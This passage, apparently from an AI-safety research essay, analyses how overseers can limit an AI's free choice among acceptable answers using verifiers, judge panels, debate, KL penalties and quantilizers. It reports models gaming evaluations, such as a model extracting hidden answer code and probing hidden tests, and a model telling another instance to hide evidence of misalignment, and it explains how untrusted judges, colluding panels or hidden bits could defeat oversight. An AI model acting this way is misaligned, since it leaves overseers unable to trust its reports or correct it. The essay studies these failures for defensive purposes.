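Najt and colleagues show that running the walk "long enough" can be impractical. They construct maps in which *d* small units lie between each pair of neighboring large ones. A large unit can change districts only when almost all the small units between it and one of its neighbors happen to be in the district it would join, which is like getting heads on almost all of *d* coin tosses. The walk needs at least 17 million steps to make its choice even roughly uniform when *d* is 30, and at least 11 trillion when *d* is 50. These maps are artificial, but they also found evidence that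 the walk progresses slowly on maps that experts use for redistricting.

Other samplers take larger steps. One merges two neighboring districts, draws a random tree of links that connects all their units, and cuts the tree where it leaves two parts with nearly equal populations. A compact district has more of these trees than a winding one, so most of the resulting districts are compact and the draws are no longer uniform over connected plans. *Empirical Sampling of Connected Graph Partitions for Redistricting* (2020) cites merge-split, a reversible version that lets experts correct the draws towards a distribution they specify.

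*A Uniformly Random Solution to Algorithmic Redistricting* presents an algorithm that samples uniformly from districting plans that meet limits on compactness and population. The algorithm can then discard plans that break stricter rules, which narrows the set but keeps the draw uniform among the plans that remain.

With either approach, experts have to decide how compact a district should be and how to divide the state into units. Najt and colleagues found that this division can affect popular samplers in surprising ways, so two experts who agree on every legal criterion might still get different comparison plans.

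#### Allen v. Milligan

Disputes over race are harder to resolve than disputes over shape. In *Allen v. Milligan* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether Alabama's congressional plan likely violated Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which forbids states to deny or limit the right to vote on account of race. The plan had one majority-Black district, and the challengers argued that it should have had two.

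Alabama asked the Supreme Court to compare its plan with computer-drawn maps. The state argued that this "race-neutral benchmark" fitted the Voting Rights Act best because the maps never took race into account (Willamette Law Online, *Allen v. Milligan*, 2023). Challengers would then have had to show that the enacted plan differed from an average plan drawn this way (Democracy Docket, *Breaking Down the Supreme Court's Voting Rights Act Decision Out of Alabama*).

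The Court rejected the benchmark as "compelling neither in theory nor in practice" (quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker, 2023). The theoretical problem was how the set was defined. If most maps drawn without regard to race have one majority-Black district or none, a plan with one looks ordinary. But if the law sometimes requires a second such district, that comparison cannot show whether the plan is lawful. The Union of Concerned Scientists similarly objects, in *The US Supreme Court Upholds the Voting Rights Act, and Election Science*, that ignoring race is not the same as being neutral about it.

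The simulations did not match the task that Alabama's mapmakers had faced. One expert's maps used the 2010 census instead of the 2020 census and left out criteria such as keeping communities of interest together. The Court also saw no reliable way to choose between competing simulations.

This decision concerned one use of computer-drawn maps. The Union of Concerned Scientists still considers such maps useful for showing the trade-offs between compactness, existing boundaries and respect for communities, which often conflict.

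The legal test has since changed. In April 2026, in *Louisiana v. Callais*, the Court voted six to three to strike down a Louisiana map with two majority-Black districts, which the state had redrawn to comply with Section 2. A state now violates Section 2 only if the evidence strongly suggests that it intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race, according to *Supreme Court weakens Voting Rights Act in major redistricting case* (CBS News). The majority held that this reading follows from the statute's text. Justice Elena Kagan's dissent called the law "all but dead-letter", and *Bang, Bang, Bang* (Karlan, 2026) also argues that the decision kills off the Act.

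A map that Louisiana had drawn to satisfy the law therefore turned out to be unlawful. A larger sample of plans could not have prevented this, because the dispute was about which criteria the plans had to meet.

#### Testing an AI's choice against rival sets

Given this history, overseers of an AI system should publish the criteria for their acceptable set, including who the judges were and how the overseers combined their verdicts, so that people with other standards can object. They should also check whether a conclusion about the AI's choices holds under rival definitions of the set.

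Suppose an assistant recommends library B half the time and library C the other half. If a library must be accepted by every judge to count as acceptable, and only B and C are, the choice is uniform. If acceptance by a majority is enough, and A also qualifies, C comes up 1.5 times as often as it should. If acceptance by one judge is enough, and six libraries qualify, C comes up three times as often as it should.

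An overseer who considered only the libraries that every judge accepts would find nothing wrong, while one who used only the widest set might suspect a hidden objective. But the assistant might be applying the strictest judge's standard. To find out, the overseer could give it other tasks and ask it to choose among libraries that all the judges accept, so that differences in standards could not explain a preference.

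## What if the judge of acceptability cannot be trusted?

Unlike the panels in the previous section, real verifiers make honest mistakes, the answering AI may be able to fool them, and an AI verifier may also have its own aims. Under uniform sampling, a bad answer that the verifier wrongly accepts is as likely to be chosen as the best one.

### Honest mistakes

Suppose a sampler draws candidates uniformly from a large collection, and a fraction *a* of them is acceptable. The verifier wrongly accepts a fraction *f* of the unacceptable candidates and wrongly rejects a fraction *g* of the acceptable ones. Unacceptable candidates that pass then make up *f*(1 − *a*) of the collection, and acceptable ones that pass make up (1 − *g*)*a*. The bad share, meaning the fraction of passing answers that are unacceptable, is

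*f*(1 − *a*) / (*f*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *g*)*a*).

The table applies one verifier, with *f* = 1% and *g* = 10%, to three collections of a million candidates.

| Acceptable candidates | Good answers that pass | Bad answers that pass | Bad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 810,000 | 1,000 | 0.12% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 52% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 99% |

The top row could describe a capable model's own proposals, most of which are good before anyone checks them. The bottom row is closer to a uniform draw from a large collection, where acceptable answers are rare. To reduce the share of bad answers among those accepted to 1% in that row, the verifier could accept only about one in 1.1 million bad candidates.

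The false-acceptance rate *f* also depends on the collection. Tests reject nearly every string of random characters, so *f* is far below 1% for random text, but *a* is far lower too. The important quantity is the number of bad answers that pass the tests per good answer, which was more than a million in the earlier example of a program with twenty places for an undetected flaw.

#### Why a skilled proposer stops helping

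Suppose a verifier would pass 100 acceptable answers and 100 unacceptable ones. A capable model proposes one of these acceptable answers 90% of the time and one of these unacceptable answers 0.1% of the time. The other 9.9% of its proposals fail. If overseers use the first proposal that passes, they get an unacceptable answer about 0.11% of the time. If they instead correct for the model's probabilities, so that all 200 passing answers are equally likely, they get an unacceptable answer half the time.

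The correction makes bad answers 450 times as common, even though the model and the verifier are unchanged. Among the answers that pass the verifier, the model prefers good ones to bad ones. Requiring uniform sampling removes all such preferences, including the useful ones, so the bad answers that the verifier wrongly accepts are chosen more often.

An experiment on older models shows that the proposer's skill matters. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write programs until one passed a benchmark's short list of tests, then ran the passing programs through a longer list. Passing programs from weaker models failed the longer list more often. More attempts don't lower this failure rate, so some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o however many times they tried. A uniform sampler is an extreme case of a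 weak proposer because it has no skill.

Stroebl and colleagues also calculated that if a wrong program that passes does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, it was best to stop after five attempts or fewer with each of the four models they compared. This is because easy problems are solved early, and on the hard ones that remain, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. The models are out of date, but the limit on what resampling can achieve applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers. A proof checker avoids this limit because a formal proof that passes is correct.

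### How accurate are the tests for code?

Two audits by OpenAI found serious errors in widely used coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model has to fix a reported issue, and the fix counts only if it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions.

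The largest group, 35.5% of the audited problems, had tests that required details the description did not specify. In one case the tests import a function by a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description did not mention.

OpenAI chose these problems because a model kept failing them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But the roughly 82 flawed problems are still about 16% of all 500, even if the rest have no flaws. Such tests would remove many sound designs from an acceptable set. They also favor models that already know the expected answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one, its reasoning showed that it knew about a required detail from the project's release notes.

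OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, as before, and others have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.

The second audit also compared AI and human reviewers. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, marked 200 tasks as broken, and experienced engineers marked 249. The largest difference concerned tests that check too little. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), while the AI-assisted review gave it to 4.1% (about 30). This is some evidence that AI reviewers overlook false acceptance more than people do. One possible reason is that a false acceptance looks like a success,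 so there is no failed attempt to investigate, as there is after a false rejection.

Neither audit measured *f* or *g*, because both counted flawed tasks rather than misjudged answers. Allamanis and Yin's figure of 18.7%, for programs that passed their tests but differed from the reference solution, is closer to a measure of the bad share. But a language model proposed those programs, so a uniform draw from all passing programs could be much more likely to produce a bad one.

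### Errors in judging unfinished answers

A process verifier scores an answer while the model is still writing it. Overseers could use these scores as the estimated counts in sampling by counting, but small errors at each step can compound into a large one.

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give an example in which an answer is a string of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and is acceptable if it contains no *c*. The process verifier correctly rules out *c* but scores every partial string ending in *a* slightly too high. If the score is 10% too high, the sampler picks *a* about 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The total variation distance from a uniform choice is about 0.06 for strings of ten letters and about 0.55 for strings of 1,000 letters.

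Their remedy is to let the sampler erase what it has written. At each step it adds a letter, removes the last one or stays where it is. An inflated score raises the chance of entering a branch and the chance of backing out of it by the same factor. These effects cancel in the long run, so errors in scoring unfinished answers no longer affect which finished answer comes out. If the reference distribution is uniform and the verdict is yes-or-no, the overseers can get as close to a uniform result as they want by letting the sampler run long enough.

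The cancellation requires an exact verdict on the finished answer. If the final check wrongly accepts some answers, the sampler is as likely to choose each of those as any other accepted answer. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for an inexact final verdict. It ensures that most good answers are not too much rarer than they should be, but it does not limit how much more common a harmful answer can become, and the uniform-sampling requirement depends on such a limit.

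The method is also slow. The number of moves grows with the cube of the answer's length, or the square with a known improvement, so a 1,000-token answer would take on the order of a million moves or more. In a test where a small language model wrote Python test cases, 37.4% of the outputs were distinct with backtracking and 37.0% without it, though backtracking did bring the lengths of the test cases closer to the target distribution.

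### A verifier that the AI can fool

A verifier's average false-acceptance rate is a poor measure of its reliability when the AI can search for flawed answers that the verifier accepts. A test suite that rejects 99.99% of flawed programs will not stop an AI that knows how to write a flawed program that passes.

A single trick can also fill the acceptable set with bad answers. Suppose 1,000 sound programs pass the tests, and somebody finds a line of code that makes the testing software report a pass whatever the rest of the program does. If the line works in a million flawed programs, they all join the set, and an AI that samples uniformly, as required, returns a sound program only about 0.1% of the time. An AI that ignored the requirement could also use the trick to pass any program it chose.

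#### The measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

Current models do look for such tricks. METR, which tests AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had evaluated with its standard setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

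| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

For the same model and answers, the estimate changes more than twentyfold depending on what counts as an acceptable solution. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. Even the lowest depends on METR having detected the cheating, since an undetected attempt counts as a success. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ in ordinary use.

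A verifier that checks only the finished code can't determine how the model produced it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. The copied code may have been sound.

#### Judges made from language models

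Tests can't score a research plan, so overseers often use a reward model. UK AISI warns that a reward model trained on flawed human judgments can learn to approve answers that are subtly wrong or harmful, and that a capable misaligned model could systematically exploit these errors. *Diffuse AI Control on Fuzzy Tasks* (Terekhov, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2026) found that a capable model can do poor work on a hard-to-grade task and still get high scores from a weaker model.

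UK AISI expects that fixing tricks as people notice them will leave the harder-to-catch ones untouched, and asks whether it could lead models to develop increasingly complex tricks. METR makes a similar point about GPT-5.6 Sol, whose bad behavior was fairly easy to see. METR could become more worried if future models were seen misbehaving much less often, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

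### A judge with aims of its own

An AI that judges another AI's answers might try to make a harmful answer more likely to be chosen, either by rejecting harmless answers or by accepting harmful ones that do not belong in the set. Of these two methods, only rejecting harmless answers has a limited effect.

Suppose the acceptable set has *n* answers, of which *m* are harmful, so the harmful share is *h* = *m*/*n*. A judge that wrongly rejects a fraction *g* of the set does the most damage by rejecting only harmless answers. All *m* harmful answers then remain among (1 − *g*)*n*, and their share is

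*m*/((1 − *g*)*n*) = *h*/(1 − *g*).

A judge that wrongly rejects a fraction *g* of the acceptable answers can raise the harmful share of those that remain by at most a factor of 1/(1 − *g*). If one acceptable answer in a thousand is harmful, a judge that rejects half of the set can raise the share from 0.1% to 0.2%, and one that rejects 90% can raise it to 1%.

Now suppose the judge never rejects a good answer but accepts some bad ones. The set has 1,000 acceptable answers, one of them harmful, and there are ten billion unacceptable candidates. If the judge wrongly accepts one in 100,000 of those, it is still right about 99.999% of all candidates, but it adds 100,000 answers to the set. If it adds only harmful ones, the harmful share of the set rises from 0.1% to 99%.

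False rejections are also easier to detect. Overseers can send the judge answers they already know are acceptable. If it rejects half of all acceptable answers at random, it has only about a one in a thousand chance of accepting ten in a row. But if it wrongly accepts one in 100,000 unacceptable answers, overseers would need to send about 300,000 of them to have a 95% chance of catching even one wrongful acceptance. Either test fails if the judge recognizes the planted answers and treats them honestly.

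Wrongful rejections also usually do less harm than wrongful acceptances in ordinary use because, as Stroebl and colleagues point out, the system can keep sampling until a correct answer passes.

#### Giving the judge only a veto

Overseers could therefore let an untrusted judge reject answers but never admit them. A check they trust, such as their own tests, would first decide which answers are eligible. If 2% of the eligible answers are harmful, a judge that rejects half of all eligible answers can raise the harmful share to at most 4%.

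A veto is still dangerous when the set is small. With libraries A, B and C, a judge that wrongly rejects A raises the chance of recommending C from one third to one half, and also rejecting B makes C certain. In a large set, the judge could achieve the same result with a reasonable-sounding rule that only a few answers satisfy. The tests that required a particular function name show that an incidental detail can exclude many correct solutions even when the programmers who write the tests are honest. Overseers should therefore measure how much of the set a judge removes and ask for reasons when it removes a lot.

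### Would several judges be enough?

Requiring several judges to agree takes advantage of the same asymmetry, since it makes false acceptances rarer but false rejections more common. The table assumes that 0.01% of the candidates are acceptable, and that each judge wrongly accepts 1% of unacceptable answers and wrongly rejects 10% of acceptable ones. The last column also assumes that the judges share a blind spot, so that all of them wrongly accept the same one in a thousand unacceptable answers.

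| Who must accept | Acceptable answers rejected | Bad share, independent errors | Bad share, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Three of five judges | 0.9% | 9% | 91% |
| All three judges | 27% | 1.4% | 93% |
| All five judges | 41% | Less than 0.001% | 94% |

Requiring five judges to agree eliminates nearly all bad answers when their errors are independent, but with the shared blind spot, five judges are barely better than one. In that case, unanimity does slightly worse than a majority vote because it removes more good answers and none of the bad ones that every judge accepts.

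The judges on a panel would therefore have to make unusually independent errors. In this example, a uniform draw from the answers that all five judges accept has a bad share of 1% or less only if at most about one unacceptable answer in 1.7 million fools all five. Copies of one model are unlikely to manage this, since an answer that exploits one copy's weakness will often fool the others. Models from different companies may share training data, which could also correlate their errors.

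The panel would also have to resist collusion. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, a model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. This is a reason not to count several instances of one model as several judges, though it doesn't show that a panel of models would collude. If the panel combines tests, people and unrelated models, its members are more likely to fail in different ways. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, for example, the engineers identified problems that the AI-assisted review had undercounted.

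### What would debate have to achieve?

Debate would help most with answers whose flaws are hard to find but easy to recognize once a second AI points them out. Buhl and colleagues list several conditions for their safety case that also apply when debate decides which answers are acceptable:

- The human judges' systematic errors have to stay within a known bound, even when a debater plays on their biases.
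- A debater must not be able to win with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can find with a realistic amount of computation.
- Training has to ensure that the debaters use their best arguments. A misaligned debater might never mention a winning objection, so that training doesn't reinforce it.
- If a model stands in for the human judge during training, it has to imitate human judgment faithfully. That model could instead misrepresent it, perhaps in collusion with the system in training.

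Buhl and colleagues expect random errors by human judges to cancel out during training. But when overseers admit an answer to a set on a single verdict, a wrongly admitted answer stays there with the same weight as any other. Repeating the debate helps with such errors. Buhl and colleagues' safety case accepts an especially important research paper only if it passes every one of several debates, though this doesn't correct errors that all the judges share.

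The safety case also concerns a different quantity, the error rate of a trained agent's own answers. Even if at most 1% of the agent's answers are bad, more than 1% of all the answers the debate would accept could be bad. The same debate could therefore support a strong safety argument for an ordinary trained agent but a very weak one for uniform sampling.

Debate could also reject good answers. Researchers may recognize a promising plan from experience without being able to defend it step by step, and a debate would go against it. The protocol that Buhl and colleagues propose gives no answer to questions whose result is too sensitive to small errors. This would remove acceptable answers from the set, which is usually less dangerous than admitting unacceptable ones. It is more worrying that an argument could use one word in different senses in different parts, because judges who see only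 one part would miss the inconsistency. The proposed protocol does not prevent this.

The safety case excludes questions that involve value judgments, but whether an answer is good enough often depends on one. Overseers would first have to turn "acceptable" into factual questions, such as whether a program handles every date in the records. They would have to settle the standards behind those questions some other way.

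The evidence for debate is still limited. In experiments with human and AI debaters, debate has improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judges lacked. According to Buhl and colleagues, these gains have not yet extended to settings with little or no information gap. UK AISI adds that researchers have struggled to show benefits from debates of more than two turns, even with frontier models.

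### What can human spot checks show?

Overseers can measure the share of passing answers that are bad by checking a random sample of them, without knowing *a*, *f* or *g*. If the share is 1%, the chance of finding no bad answers in 299 checks is just under 5%, so about 300 checks without a bad answer are good evidence that the share is below 1%. Equally good evidence that it is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 such checks.

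The sample of answers that people check must come from the same distribution as the answers users will receive. If people check only a capable model's favorite proposals, they could find almost no bad answers, while a uniform draw from everything that passes would return a bad answer half the time, as in the example with 200 passing answers. The AI also must not be able to tell which answers people will check. Overseers can't assume it will be unable to tell, because METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment.

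Spot checks work only if the reviewers can recognize a bad answer. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, three experts independently reviewed each candidate problem to remove faulty ones. The OpenAI audit later found faults in about 82 of the 500 problems that survived, even though the experts had looked for such faults and nobody had tried to hide them. An unreported flaw in library C would be harder to find, and 300 reviewers who didn't know about the flaw could approve 300 modules that use C.

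## Can free choice be limited without defining the acceptable set?

Overseers can try to limit an AI's free choice without saying which answers are acceptable. They could keep the AI close to what trusted people would do, let it select only among the better answers from a trusted source, ask it only questions with one correct answer, or make some of the choices themselves. Each approach requires overseers to trust something else in place of a defined set.

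### Staying close to human behavior

The commenter who raised sandbagging in response to *Unexploitable search* preferred to penalize the AI for departing from human behavior. In this proposal, the AI writes part of an answer, and a person continues it as effectively and safely as they can. People can't do this for every answer, so developers train a second model to imitate the human continuations. They then train the AI with a KL penalty for diverging from the imitator.

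Suppose trusted programmers who need a date module choose library A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%. The three libraries earn the same visible reward, so at the optimum the assistant recommends them in the same proportions as the programmers do. If it always recommended C, its KL divergence would be ln 10, or 2.3 nats per request (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If programmers chose C only one time in a million, the divergence would be 13.8 nats. The penalty is largest for answers that people would find very strange, and the commenter thought exploitation would often look strange. But the penalty does little about a flaw in a popular library. If programmers already choose C 60% of the time, an assistant that copies them recommends C almost twice as often as one that chooses uniformly.

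Pfau first objected that this penalty has the same defect as an entropy bonus, which an assistant can increase by randomizing variable names, but he later said he had misunderstood the proposal. A KL penalty avoids this particular defect. The divergence of a whole text equals the divergence in the choice of design plus the average divergence in the spelling once the design is fixed, and neither part can be negative. An assistant that always recommends C therefore has a divergence of at least 2.3 nats, however it chooses its variable names. The penalty also doesn't require anyone to sort texts into designs, because the programmers' habits determine how much weight each design gets.

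His remaining objections were that the method needs continuing human work and stops being useful once the AI is more capable than the people it copies. He had in mind AI systems that do AI research at roughly human level or above, and he didn't want to assume that suitable people would be available. He said he could imagine preferring the commenter's method if he had cheap access to capable enough people, but he would still want to know how many demonstrations it needs and how long training takes to remove a bad habit, such as importing an insecure package at the start of a program.

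A system trained this way can do somewhat better than its imitator. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) report in *Modeling Strong and Human-like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that in chess and Go, search with a KL penalty plays better than imitation alone and predicts strong players' moves better. But the result of a game provides a reliable score. In research, a person might propose a brilliant plan and a subtly sabotaged one equally rarely, say once in a billion times, and the penalty would treat the two identically.

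#### Can the AI exploit the imitator's mistakes?

The penalty measures the AI's distance from an imitator, which is a model of the programmers. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that an AI can stay close to the imitator and be far from the programmers themselves. Suppose the programmers never write a module that sends customer records to an outside server, but the imitator gives such modules a probability of one in 10,000 because its training data doesn't rule them out. The imitator is nearly perfect by the usual measure of training error. An AI that always writes these modules has a divergence of 9.2 nats from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the programmers.

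More data may not solve this. Cohen and colleagues study an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to shorter ones. For any explanation of how the programmers behave, there is a variant that matches it until some event that has never happened before, and then does whatever earns the most reward. Both fit the data equally well. If the variant takes 20 more bits to describe, it has about a millionth of the original's weight. An AI that waits for the event and then follows the variant has a total divergence from the imitator of at most about 20 bits, no matter how long it continues. As the data grow, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but extremely slowly. Having people continue the AI's own partial answers would help with the new situations those people see, but not with those that come up later.

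Cohen and colleagues also tested a real language model. An AI played a teacher and received more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. The base version of Mixtral, an open-weight model, played the student and also served as the reference distribution. The researchers capped the teacher's total divergence from that distribution at 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With a cap of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and brought half the maximum reward. It used much of its allowed divergence early to establish the silence, and staying silent after that added almost nothing to the total. With a cap of 10 nats, it did the same less successfully.

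Adopting a behavior that the reference produces once in 22,000 times takes about 10 nats of divergence. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the model's training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the AI was probably further from the human data than its divergence limit suggests. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the base model's conversations better than the 10-nat teacher's in 85% of comparisons, and better than the 20-nat teacher's in 89%. The test is small and doesn't confirm every step of the theory, but it is good evidence that a limit on total divergence can allow an obviously bad habit.

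Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. This is compatible with the result above, because the silent teacher did not simply imitate. It was also trained for reward, which made a rare behavior of the imitator common.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. It keeps every model of the programmers that is plausible given the data, and gives each answer the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it.

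| | Library A | Library B | Leaks records | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% | – |
| Model 2 | 50% | 49% | 1% | – |
| Model 3 | 55% | 43% | 2% | – |
| Cautious imitator | 50% | 40% | 0% | 10% |

If the plausible models include an accurate model of the programmers, an AI within a given divergence of the cautious imitator is also within that divergence of the programmers. The imitator asks for help less often as it learns. But nobody knows how to compute the imitator for a large language model, so the remedy is untested.

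### Quantilizers

A quantilizer picks at random from the best answers in a trusted reference distribution. Jessica Taylor proposed it while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. The reference distribution could be a set of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

Overseers choose a fraction *q* and rank the reference's answers by score. They keep the top-scoring answers whose reference probabilities add up to *q*, then draw one in proportion to its reference probability. At *q* = 1 this imitates the reference, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a search for the highest score.

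The four-tier example had 11,110 answers, with qualities from 0.7 to 1.0. If the reference is uniform over them, *q* = 1% gives an average quality of about 0.91 and *q* = 10% gives about 0.81. These averages match those from uniform sampling with cutoffs of 0.9 and 0.8, but the overseers choose a share of the answers instead of a minimum score, so they don't need to know how good the best answer is.

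#### The bound on harm

The answers that a quantilizer keeps have a total reference probability of *q*. Making their probabilities add up to 1 means dividing each by *q*, so no answer is more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the reference. Let *Q*(*y*) be the quantilizer's probability of giving answer *y*, π₀(*y*) the reference probability, and *d*(*y*) the damage that the answer does, which is never negative. Then

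Σ *Q*(*y*) *d*(*y*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ π₀(*y*) *d*(*y*).

With *q* = 1%, expected harm is at most 100 times the reference's. If one in 100,000 of the trusted programmers' answers is harmful, the quantilizer gives a harmful answer at most one time in 1,000. If one in 100 of their answers is harmful, the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. So for the bound to be useful, *q* has to be much larger than the reference's rate of harm.

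This is the same cap on over-weighting, with the reference distribution replacing the uniform one. It holds for any score, even one supplied by a misaligned AI, as long as something other than the AI makes the random draw. With *q* = 1%, an AI that controls the scores can hide at most about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100) in each answer, compared with thousands in a long program that it writes freely. No other rule under the same cap achieves a higher average score than a quantilizer, because a quantilizer already gives the highest-scoring answers as much probability as the cap allows.

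Overseers can approximate a quantilizer by collecting 1,000 drafts from the reference and picking one of the ten best at random. No answer is then more than 100 times as likely as it is in the reference. The number of drafts needed grows as *q* shrinks, so this is impractical if only one answer in a billion is good. Training a model to act as a quantilizer would avoid the need for so many drafts, but how to do this is an open problem, according to an author's reply in a discussion published by Forethought, a research organization.

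*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lets the designer rank equally good actions in any order. If A, B and C tie and C is ranked first, a quantilizer with *q* = 10% recommends C every time, even though the programmers choose it only 10% of the time. The designer can avoid this by keeping every tied answer in its reference proportion.

#### When does the bound fail?

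The bound is relative to the reference, so it gives no protection if the reference is bad. Suppose overseers use an AI's own proposals as the reference, and 60% of them use flawed library C. A quantilizer with *q* of 60% or less could then recommend C every time. The commenter on *Unexploitable search* had a similar worry about using a base model, which might be pursuing a hidden aim or be much less capable than people. A model that imitates trustworthy people can also make mistakes that they never would. If one in 10,000 of the programs it writes leaks records, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% could write a program that leaks them one time in 100.

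The bound is also weaker for a series of choices. In the earlier example of an attack that needs five modules, suppose trusted programmers would write each piece by chance once in 1,000 times, and so complete the attack once in 10¹⁵ attempts. A quantilizer with *q* = 1% could include each piece 100 times as often, or one time in ten. It would then complete the attack once in 100,000 attempts, ten billion times as often as the programmers. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. Overseers could bring the factor back to 100 by drawing all five modules as a single answer, but they would have to score complete sets of modules.

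The derivation also assumes that damage is never negative. Hidden benefits from some answers can offset the harm from others in the reference's average. Suppose half of the reference's answers bring a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half do hidden damage of 1,000. The reference's average damage is zero, but if the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer with *q* = 50% does damage of 1,000 every time. Carey proves that the guarantee still holds if there is a known limit on hidden benefits, and that it fails if neither hidden benefits nor damage is limited.

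#### Tests of quantilizers

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from the real aim. In one, the aim was to move a hopping robot forward, but the score measured how far the robot leaned. In all three tasks, the quantilizers achieved more of the real aim than systems that maximized the score. They did much better than plain imitation only with the hopping robot, and only at *q* = 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, one of which, a pinball game, was the only task the guarantee covered. This is decent evidence against maximizing a faulty score, but weak evidence that a quantilizer improves on copying people.

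More recent experiments test a related idea, spreading the choice over several high-scoring drafts. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) used a simulation with 60,000 responses in which the score was wrong for only the top 5%. Once there were about 50 drafts, spreading the choice gave about 10% more true reward than always taking the highest-scoring one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit for robots that select among 75 possible actions. Without any selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely, and the better settings raised this by eight or nine percentage points. Most of that gain was lost when the choice was spread very widely.

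*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts a penalty from the score when the estimate is uncertain. This works if bad answers look unusual, but a module that uses library C looks like any other. All three papers study errors in a score, and none shows what happens when a model deliberately exploits its free choice.

### Questions with one correct answer

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose removing the choice altogether. Their Scientist AI would not pursue goals. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Given the data and starting assumptions, the laws of probability normally allow only one answer. Bengio and colleagues consider having a single answer essential because a hidden agent could use a choice among equally correct answers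 to influence events.

Suppose someone asks for the probability that library C has an unreported flaw, and the evidence supports 20%. A common scoring rule penalizes a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Under this rule, the expected penalty is 0.50 for answering 20% and 0.64 for answering 5%, which would make C look safer. A forecaster therefore loses reward by understating the risk, while an assistant that recommends C loses no visible reward.

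Small distortions barely raise the expected penalty, though. Answering 19% instead of 20% adds only 0.0003, which imperfect training could easily miss. If overseers prohibited libraries with a risk above 19.5%, that difference would get C approved. Bengio and colleagues suggest estimating how far off each probability might be and using a stricter threshold when the error could be large.

#### When can several answers be correct?

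A question can still have more than one correct answer if its premise is impossible. The probability of one event given another is the probability that both occur divided by the probability of the second. If the second event is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so training cannot penalize any answer. Bengio and colleagues would therefore reject questions with contradictory or extremely unlikely premises.

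A forecast can also make itself true. If developers trust the system, predicting that library A will be the most popular next year could make it so, and so could predicting library C. The system would then be free to choose between two correct forecasts. Bengio and colleagues would ask the system for the probability in a world where nobody sees the forecast. This removes the choice, but that world must not contradict the data, or the zero-divided-by-zero problem returns. The answer may also be wrong for the real world, where people do see the forecast.

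Bengio and colleagues also expect theories with hidden goals to be rare, since ten extra bits of description make a theory 1,024 times less probable. Cohen and colleagues' idealized imitator gave its dangerous variants a low weight for the same reason, but an AI trained for reward could still exploit them. The Scientist AI is not trained for reward on real-world outcomes, though Bengio and colleagues say this threat needs more research.

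#### How much open-ended work fits?

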